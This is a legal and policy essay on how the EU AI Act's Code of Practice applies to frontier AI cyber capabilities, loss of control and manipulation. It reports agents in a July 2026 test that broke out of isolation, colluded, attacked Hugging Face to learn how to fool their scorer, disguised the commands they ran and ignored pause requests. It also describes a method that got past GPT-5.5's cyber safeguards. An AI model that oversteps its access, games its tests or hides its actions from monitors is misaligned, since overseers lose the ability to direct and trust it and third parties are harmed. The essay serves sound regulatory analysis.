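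The other is *asymmetric impact*. Millions of computers run the same operating systems and browsers, so a small group that finds one flaw can attack all of them. A model adds to the asymmetry because the group can run many copies of it at once.

Cyberattacks can also cascade, for example from a payment company to the shops that depend on it. Their effects are easier to reverse than those of an epidemic, because a company can restore its systems from backups, though it cannot get stolen data back.

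The impact of an attack on widely used software spreads from firm to firm, which nearly fits the Code's wording on propagation. However, the impact spreads through the supply chain of the attacked software, while the Act refers to the value chain of the AI model. As with weapons, the better argument is that the ability to attack spreads with every product built on the model.

Unlike with weapons, defenders against cyberattacks need the same skill as attackers. A model that finds a flaw can help a criminal exploit it or help the software's developer fix it. The Code lists the "offence-defence balance" among the sources of systemic risk, and both companies relied on this idea when they gave defenders access first.

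### The simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from an initial survey to full control, and AISI estimates that humans need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

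In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

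Each version of Mythos Preview made only ten attempts, so the newer one's better result could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of the 20 attempts between them, the newer one would finish at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. This matters under the Code because the model's measured ability rose while its name stayed the same. The safety margin has to allow for such gains, and if a company deliberately changes a model enough to undermine the earlier justification, it must complete a new assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

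AISI notes that in its simulations the model starts with access to an undefended network and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but says it does not know how the model would do against well-defended ones.

Taking over one such network would not be a large-scale sophisticated attack, but repeating it might be. At the April success rate, an attacker who made one attempt on each of 100 similar networks would expect to take over 30. A human expert working 40 hours a week would need 15 weeks to take over that many. This comparison overstates what an attacker could do, because the attacker would first have to get into each network, and real companies usually have at least some alarms.

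AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, in hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend as well. The timeline estimates in a Signatory's Framework depend heavily on which trend the company uses. If the next tier corresponded to tasks eight times as long, the company would expect to reach it in 24 months on the older estimate and 14 months on the newer one.

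AISI limits how much text a model may process in these tests to keep results comparable, so the results understate what the models can do. Only six of the tasks take humans eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the tests can hardly measure further progress.

Some of the scores may also be too high. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government post from June, warns that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world use.

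AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no test of Astra on the simulated networks. It does include a test of whether Astra attacks targets nobody asked it to attack, which concerns loss of control more than misuse.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The evidence on Astra therefore comes mainly from OpenAI and from Irregular, an outside security lab. OpenAI assesses cyber capability at two levels, and both definitions refer to zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers do not yet know about.

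- *High*, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*: the model can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days, or can meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.
- *Critical*, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026): the model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

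OpenAI can rate a model High if it assists people, but a Critical model can work without a skilled person. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and named Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of them from its training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and succeeded with a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

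The most relevant tests used widely used software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and ordinary research tools, supervised it for safety, and offered no advice. Astra broke through a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers.

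According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

These findings are hard to reconcile. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI may have given the model more resources, since Astra could use up to 64 helper agents in OpenAI's own tests. The published tests by OpenAI's experts give one browser and one operating system as examples, while the definition of Critical refers to "many" systems. OpenAI therefore had to use some judgement and erred on the side of caution, as Anthropic does with CB-1.

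The decision also leaves OpenAI without a tier that its models have not reached, which Measure 4.1 requires, at least under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, where Critical is the highest tier. OpenAI needs to define a higher one, such as success against networks with active defenders, and may already have done so in the Framework that it gives the AI Office. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI had outlined how its safety work corresponds to the Code. A week later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra.

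### Restricting users or restricting functions

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* describes the programme as a head start for the defenders of software that billions of people depend on. The named launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, but not the European Commission. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that there were nearly 50 partners at launch and that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations.

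In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) considers the restriction justified. He notes that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The makers of that software needed time to repair the flaws before many people had a model that could find them.

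OpenAI mainly restricted what people could do with Astra. The model went first to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the general version helps with defensive tasks such as security code review but blocks the creation of attack code. Only a small group of testers could initially use Astra for advanced cyber work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

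Anthropic seems to have moved towards the same approach. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two sets of safeguards, a strict set for the public and a looser one for vetted organisations.

Limiting a model's functions lets far more people benefit from it, but safety then depends on the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the test prompts are unusually hard, but the calculation shows why the model's own refusals are not enough. OpenAI also has classifiers that block requests, stricter limits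 for accounts it considers high-risk, and monitoring that can stop a task.

Such safeguards can be bypassed. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a single method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The Code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" but does not specify how many hours of expert effort they should withstand.

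Stronger safeguards also hinder honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring might stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the developer interface stops.

### What the Code required

In its posts of 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI explains its decisions using its own Preparedness Framework and does not mention the Code. The table compares the main steps with the Code's requirements.

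| Step | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet its new security controls | Measure 4.2 covers development, so a company may not continue work whose risks are unacceptable |
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Restriction "as necessary"; Measure 5.1 lists vetted access only as an example |
| OpenAI reserves advanced cyber work for a few testers | The same; the Code does not prescribe limits on functions |
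| OpenAI trains Astra to refuse more, adds monitoring and encrypts the model's files | Appropriate safety and security measures, largely of the company's choosing |
| OpenAI tests Astra again, and Irregular tests it independently | A new round of identification, analysis and decision; external evaluators for each systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical, weeks before release | No public announcement at that stage |

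Measure 4.2 requires its three steps only for risks that are, or will soon be, unacceptable. Neither company has publicly concluded that its model poses such a risk, and reaching a tier does not by itself make a risk unacceptable. OpenAI said on 1 September that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release.

The pause in August is the clearest match. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities and was pausing activities that did not yet meet the stricter controls. A company in that position can surely foresee that the risk may soon become unacceptable, so Measure 4.2 would have required it to act, though it could have continued work on the model under adequate safeguards. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform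 Hugging Face in July, although Astra was not involved in that attack.

Company policy and the Code overlap more than the table suggests, because Measure 1.2 requires Signatories to carry out the measures in their own Frameworks. If OpenAI's Framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development, the Code obliges OpenAI to apply them, even though the Code itself would not have required them. The public cannot check whether the Framework includes this rule without seeing the full document.

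The public knows least about the reassessment step. OpenAI published detailed results on what Astra can do and how often its safeguards work. Those results are evidence for the risk estimate that the Code requires, but the estimate belongs in the confidential Model Report.

New models had to comply from August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But Anthropic decided how to release Mythos Preview before the Commission could enforce the rules, while OpenAI released Astra a month after enforcement began.

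### How long a restriction helps

The two restrictions delay attackers only until they can get an equally capable model elsewhere. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to ChatGPT users and developers while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to a small group, although GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview had each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The Code allows Signatories with similar test results to make opposite decisions about general release, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

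Anthropic could have argued that its restriction no longer achieved much once GPT-5.5 was out. The Code directs companies to consider the capabilities of competing models but does not specify whether a competitor's release makes their own risk more acceptable. If a competitor's release did count this way, each company could cite the others' releases to justify its own, and the least cautious company would set the standard. The argument would also have been weak because the newer Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5, and a second capable model gives criminals another set of safeguards to try to defeat.

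Models that anyone can download are a bigger problem, because nobody can restrict them after release. In July 2026, AISI found that leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On that basis, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. However, AISI warns that its result does not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the recent jump in ability. That month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found that it still trailed the leading American closed models.

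The Code takes account of this catching up only in Commitment 6, which no longer requires a company to protect a model against theft once a more capable model is available for download. The Code has no similar rule for ending restrictions on who may use a model or for what, so Anthropic and OpenAI must decide for themselves when defenders have had enough time.

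## Loss of control: the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. (An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line.) Of the Code's four specified systemic risks, the attack belongs mainly under loss of control, because the cyber-offence risk involves people who use a model to attack others. The Act's definition of systemic risk was written around models on a market. It is hard to apply here because the attack happened during an internal test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

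### What the Code means by loss of control

Appendix 1.4 of the Code describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough. Because the ability must be reliable, a model that follows its instructions in 99 runs but does serious damage in the hundredth also meets the description. The loss does not have to be permanent, and the model does not need to have hostile aims.

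Read literally, the Code's description of loss of control would also cover a chatbot that keeps using a word its developer has banned. The Code avoids this by tying Appendix 1 to the Act's definition of risk, which includes the severity of the harm.

Loss of control depends on what a model tends to do as well as on what it can do. Appendix 1.3.2 of the Code lists ten such propensities. Those related to control include misalignment with human intent or values, a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to other people's protected interests), harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and collusion or conflict with other AI systems. Others, such as discriminatory bias, have little to do with control.

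### The July attack

Two reports published on 26 August 2026 describe the attack. OpenAI wrote *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The company wanted to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need, so it ran the test with weaker safeguards than its products have. The main model was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to a summary of the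 investigation by Greenblatt (2026).

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But many of the 898 tasks were impossible, and none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that were stuck found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

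Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' written reasoning to find out why they attacked Hugging Face. The agents soon found a way to produce the correct strings by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. Most of those that joined the attack did so to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check.

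According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one, obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and took a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

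Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI said in a security conference presentation that it discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

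OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

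Wijk and colleagues' work supports the figures on how many agents took part and why. The evidence is weaker on what the agents reached and when OpenAI found out, because it comes largely from OpenAI's own account. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, but the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their experiments.

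Anthropic had similar incidents. The company disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

### Whether people lost control

The July events match several of the Code's propensities closely.

| Propensity in Appendix 1.3.2 | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | Agents worked on fooling the scorer instead of solving their tasks |
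| Lawlessness | Agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or "arguably unauthorized", and joined it |
| "Colluding" with other AI systems | Agents meant to work alone shared credentials, divided up the work and gave each other orders |
| Conflict with other AI systems | Some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause |
| Power-seeking | Some agents collected access and credentials because they might be useful to the group |
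| Harmful resistance to goal modification | Neither report describes agents resisting an attempt by people to correct them |

For about eleven days, OpenAI could not reliably direct these agents, mainly because it didn't know what they were doing. It could still shut them down. Once the alarm was raised, it began stopping the test runs and quarantined the internal model's weights (the files that contain the trained model). So people briefly lost control in one of the Code's three senses.

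A loss of control still counts under the Code when it has an ordinary explanation, because the Code's description depends only on whether people could direct the model. This incident can fairly be explained as an ordinary security failure. OpenAI had trained the model in ways that rewarded cheating, given it impossible tasks and run it with weak safeguards, and the model behaved accordingly. OpenAI gave a similar explanation. It found that attempts to probe the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had reinforced them.

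The ability to shut a model down also depends on accurate records of what it is doing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to make it look as if they were running one command while they ran another, and had done so in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small trials of the method and easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. If a later model used the method widely and well, its developer might not notice in time that the model needed to be shut down.

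The Code requires tiers to refer to capabilities but not to propensities, and the events also expose a weakness in this rule. It works for weapons, where a more knowledgeable model is more useful to an attacker. For loss of control, two equally capable models could carry very different risks if one gives up on an impossible task and the other keeps looking for a way around it. OpenAI found that the agents driving the attack used a great deal of reasoning effort and rarely gave up. A Signatory that defined its loss-of-control tiers only by capability would meet the Code's minimum but could overlook this persistence, the trait that mattered most in July.

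### The impact on the Union market

Loss of control is on the Code's fixed list of systemic risks, but the definition in Article 3(65) still matters for providers that have not signed the Code and for deciding how far the Act itself applies.

Judged only by its actual effects, the July attack did not have a significant impact on the Union market. The known harm affected a few companies, the private data involved was limited, and nobody has reported a lasting disruption to Hugging Face's service.

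But Article 3(65) defines a risk, of which an incident is only evidence. The definition covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so the provider has to consider what agents like these could have done. Companies across the EU download models and datasets from Hugging Face and build products with them. Agents with credentials for its production systems might have altered or deleted some of that material. They had no reason to, since they wanted information about a scorer, but the reports give no indication that people would have stopped them in time. On this view the foreseeable impact is large enough, though it depends on a chain of events that did not occur, and a provider could dispute how probable that chain was.

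The Code calls such cases "near misses", meaning situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must take near misses of similar models into account, so the July attack is relevant to Google and Mistral AI, which are both on the European Commission's list of signatories, as well as to OpenAI. Under Measure 1.3, a Signatory must also reassess its Framework, without waiting for the yearly review, if an incident involving a similar model is likely to indicate that the risks from one of its own models are unacceptable.

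The definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Only advanced models can find and combine unknown flaws over several days, so this risk was probably much higher than with earlier models. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to have comparable abilities soon. A provider outside the Code could then argue, as with help in making known weapons, that the danger is no longer specific to frontier models, just as it becomes more common.

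### Propagation from a model that nobody could buy

The last condition, that the risk or its effects "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", is the hardest to apply. OpenAI never gave the internal research model to any other firm or user and did not intend to release it, so the model lacked even the potential to spread along the chain that a model awaiting release has. On a strict reading, a model that stays with its developer can break into a hundred companies without meeting this condition, because the harm spreads over the internet rather than through the value chain.

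One way to answer this is to look at the effects. Developers use Hugging Face to distribute a very large number of AI models, so it is part of those models' value chains. If the agents had tampered with models on the platform, the damage would have reached the firms that downloaded them and those firms' customers. The value chains affected would be those of other companies' models, but Article 3(65) refers to "the value chain" without specifying whose.

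The other answer is based on the tendency behind the behaviour. OpenAI believes that the agents' unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training them to work in groups, and it also trains agents in its commercial products to cooperate. A tendency that arises from a training method can appear in any model trained that way, including those that customers build on. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack supports this, although its agents may have been following the internal model's lead. Wijk and colleagues saw hundreds of agents take assignments from a single coordinating agent.

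The second answer fits the better reading of the definition, which requires the risk to spread but not the harm. It also means that a provider has to assess whether the methods used to train a research model produce the same tendency in the models it sells, rather than whether that one research model could get out.

### When the duties start

Even if the risk is systemic, OpenAI may have had no duty under the Act to assess it in an unreleased model. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" appears to extend this duty to unreleased models, but other articles suggest that it does not apply to them.

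*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes testing. Several provisions support this reading. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before its provider places it on the market. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. This reading still gives the word "development" a meaning, because a company that sells a model must also address dangers from developing it, such as further training after the launch or theft of its files. Under this reading, these duties do not apply to a model that never reaches the market.

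The Commission's July 2025 guidelines favour the wider view. Under them, a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, and includes all the provider's later work on it, before or after release. The duties on systemic risk apply once the model meets the condition for classification, which may be before training ends. The Code's first recital similarly extends risk management to development "before and after" a model reaches the market, and under Measure 4.2 a Signatory may continue development only if the risks are acceptable.

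The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and cannot override the Act. For a purely internal model, the lawyers' reading therefore seems closer to the binding text. But under that reading, the duties would begin only when a company starts selling a model, even though an agent can damage other people's systems before then.

The exemption for activity before a model reaches the market may not fully cover the July events. It would not protect a test of GPT-5.6 Sol if customers could already use that model. Under the guidelines, the internal model may also fall outside the exemption. If OpenAI built it on the same pre-training run as a product, the Commission would treat it as another version of that product, not as a new model. OpenAI has said that the two models were comparable in scale, but that does not show whether they share a pre-training run.

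Article 2(8) also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act uses that phrase for trials that a developer plans outside the laboratory to collect data. OpenAI planned a closed test, so the argument that it became real-world testing when the agents reached Hugging Face is weak.

Signing the Code reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. As Signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted measures that expressly cover development. However, the Code requires the full assessment and the Model Report only before a model goes on the market and when certain changes occur afterwards. For an internal model, a Signatory has to run lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen and mitigate any risks they reveal. The AI Office might therefore learn very little about such a model until something went wrong.

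The Commission also could not yet enforce any of this in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only engage with providers informally until 2 August, about three weeks after the attack.

### Which reporting deadline applied

Commitment 9 of the Code requires Signatories to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm that the model's involvement led to. The period starts when the Signatory becomes aware of that involvement. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says this was 20 July.

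| Harm | Deadline | Date if counted from 20 July | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 22 July | No: nobody has reported an irreversible disruption |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's files | 5 days | 25 July | Yes |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 30 July | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 4 August | Possibly, because of the private data |

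The five-day deadline fits best, because the attack involved hundreds of agents and production systems and is hard to describe as anything less than a serious breach. Where two deadlines fit the same incident, the Signatory has to meet the shorter one. The agents' entry into OpenAI's own research cluster may count as a separate breach. OpenAI's monitoring flagged that entry on 19 July, so a cautious company would have reported by 24 July.

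The first report must cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Only the later reports have to include a root cause analysis. If OpenAI had resolved the incident on 26 August, the day it published its findings, the final report would have been due by 25 October. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The Code's deadlines allow enough time for that, but the Code leaves the analysis to the company.

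A company could argue that it did not have to report at all. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" (Article 3(49), quoted in DLA Piper, 2025) covers death and serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and it refers to AI systems, not models. Because the Act's definitions take priority over the Code's, a Signatory could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the harms in the Act, in which case the 15-day limit might apply.

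This argument would leave almost nothing in the five-day category, and the Code's drafters clearly wanted cyberattacks reported in their own right. It would probably not have helped OpenAI either. The agents took private data from Hugging Face, and if that included personal data, the breach may have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. An attack that took no personal data and did no lasting damage might fall outside the Act's list, even if it revealed the same loss of control.

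### What the Commission was told

The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public". If so, OpenAI informed them no later than 21 July, a day after it made the connection and well within five days. The same calculation is not possible for Anthropic without knowing when it became aware of the breaches. The officials gave no dates and did not say whether the companies had filed reports with the content that the Code requires. They expected more information from both companies and left open whether they would follow up formally.

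In September, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about another security incident, "RubyGems", and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted an official incident report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

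The Commission received a report about another case. Four researchers found that, between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a notice board. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met any deadline. By 1 September the Commission had also sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests after the hacking incidents.

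### Measuring the tendency

Signatories have to measure the risk of loss of control before they can assign a model to a tier, and in 2025 they had few public tools for this. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., August 2025) used a language model to match about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks to the capabilities and propensities on the EU's list. The largest share of the questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate. None covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, the capabilities most closely connected with loss of control.

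The result covers only public question sets, most of which predate the Code, so it doesn't show that companies had no internal tests. It is also weak evidence about testing in 2026, because researchers now study these behaviours by giving agents long tasks and watching what they do. Questions with right answers were unlikely to reveal whether a model would attack a third party to improve its score.

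Tests of agents at work, such as AISI's test of whether GPT-6 Astra attacks targets that nobody asked it to attack, need to separate a model's tendency from its skill. For example, if two hypothetical models each tried an unrequested attack in 30% of runs, and one succeeded in 90% of its attempts and the other in 20%, the first would complete an attack in 27% of runs and the second in 6%. A company that counted only completed attacks would think the first model was more than four times as inclined to attack. The number of attempts, including failed ones, is a better measure of tendency, but completed attacks are a better indicator of danger.

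Rarer tendencies are harder to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 1,000 leaves its task to attack someone else. A company that tests 100 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no attacks. If it then launches 20,000 agents, it should expect about 20 to attack. In July, a few agents that shared what they had found were enough to draw in hundreds. A safety margin for loss of control therefore has to account for the measured rate, the number of agents the company plans to run, and whether they can communicate.

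The July agents also made the test a less reliable measure of their skill. According to Greenblatt, within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent got its answer, so a cheating agent could have passed a task without breaking into anything, and the score would have overstated its skill. Appendix 3 of the Code requires tests to be internally valid and to minimise the risk of deception. Its example is a model that hides its abilities, but a Signatory also has to watch for models that inflate them.

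The Code's testing rules can add to the risk of losing control of a model, because evaluators must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The July attack began in a test with weakened safeguards. Appendix 4.4 already requires Signatories to isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out, and the glossary counts AI models among the possible "insider threats" to a company. After July, a Signatory that plans a cyber evaluation has good reason to assess the test itself as a source of systemic risk.

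## Harmful manipulation: when persuasion counts as a systemic risk

Harmful manipulation, the remaining specified risk in the Code, works through people's own beliefs and choices, whereas weapons, cyberattacks and runaway agents can hurt people whatever they believe. This makes manipulation hard to recognise and even harder to measure.

Appendix 1.4 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, describes harmful manipulation as the risk that a model helps to bring about a "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do. The people targeted may be "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", and the methods include persuasion, deception and messages tailored to the individual. The appendix emphasises influence that builds up over several exchanges and that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect.

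"Strategic" implies a purpose. A chatbot that mistakenly gives a million voters the wrong polling date may do as much harm as sabotage, but the error isn't strategic because nobody planned it. It fits better under false content, which a Signatory has to consider in its own search for risks. The purpose doesn't have to be a person's, since the Code also lists a model's tendency to manipulate or deceive as a source of risk.

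"Distortion" is less clear, because the Code counts persuasion among the means of distortion but does not specify where ordinary persuasion ends. A health service might use a chatbot to persuade people to get vaccinated, which would deliberately change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Few people would call this distortion if the arguments were sound and everyone knew who was behind the chatbot.

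### Large populations and powerful individuals

The Code's description of harmful manipulation does not cover a fraudster who uses a model to manipulate one pensioner into handing over her savings, but it would cover the same conversation with two million pensioners. The phrase "large populations" therefore limits the description by scale, as "at scale" does in Article 3(65), though neither phrase specifies a number.

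Manipulating decision-makers can cause large-scale harm even when few people are deceived. Someone who misleads a single central banker may affect a whole economy, which is a clear example of asymmetric impact. Propagation fits less well, because a bad interest-rate decision does not travel along the model's value chain. As with weapons, the better argument for propagation is that every product built on the model has the same persuasive ability.

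The description of harmful manipulation is also the only one of the four that mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights. It includes exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as religion or ethnic origin. A manipulated election might never affect trade figures, so a provider that read "Union market" narrowly could argue that the risk is not systemic. Signatories cannot make that argument, because harmful manipulation is on the Code's fixed list. The harm can also be hard to reverse even if opinions change back, because the winner stays in office.

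### Which rule covers a chatbot, a model and a social network

Three sets of EU rules deal with manipulation, and each applies to a different product.

| Product | Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot or other AI system | Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act | Nobody may sell or use it if it manipulates people in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
| A general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Article 55 of the AI Act, which Signatories can meet through the Code | The provider must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale manipulation |
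| A social network with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Article 34 of the Digital Services Act and the duties that follow from it | The platform must assess and reduce its effects on civic discourse and elections, among other risks |

Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour, so that the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The other two rules instead require companies to manage a risk. The ban applies no matter how simple the underlying model is.

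*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs in all manipulation, because manipulation undermines a person's ability to think a decision through. Outcome harm, such as losing money, may follow. The paper describes both the AI Act and the Code as concerned mainly with outcomes. That is clearly true of Article 5, but the Code's word "distortion" could also refer to the process.

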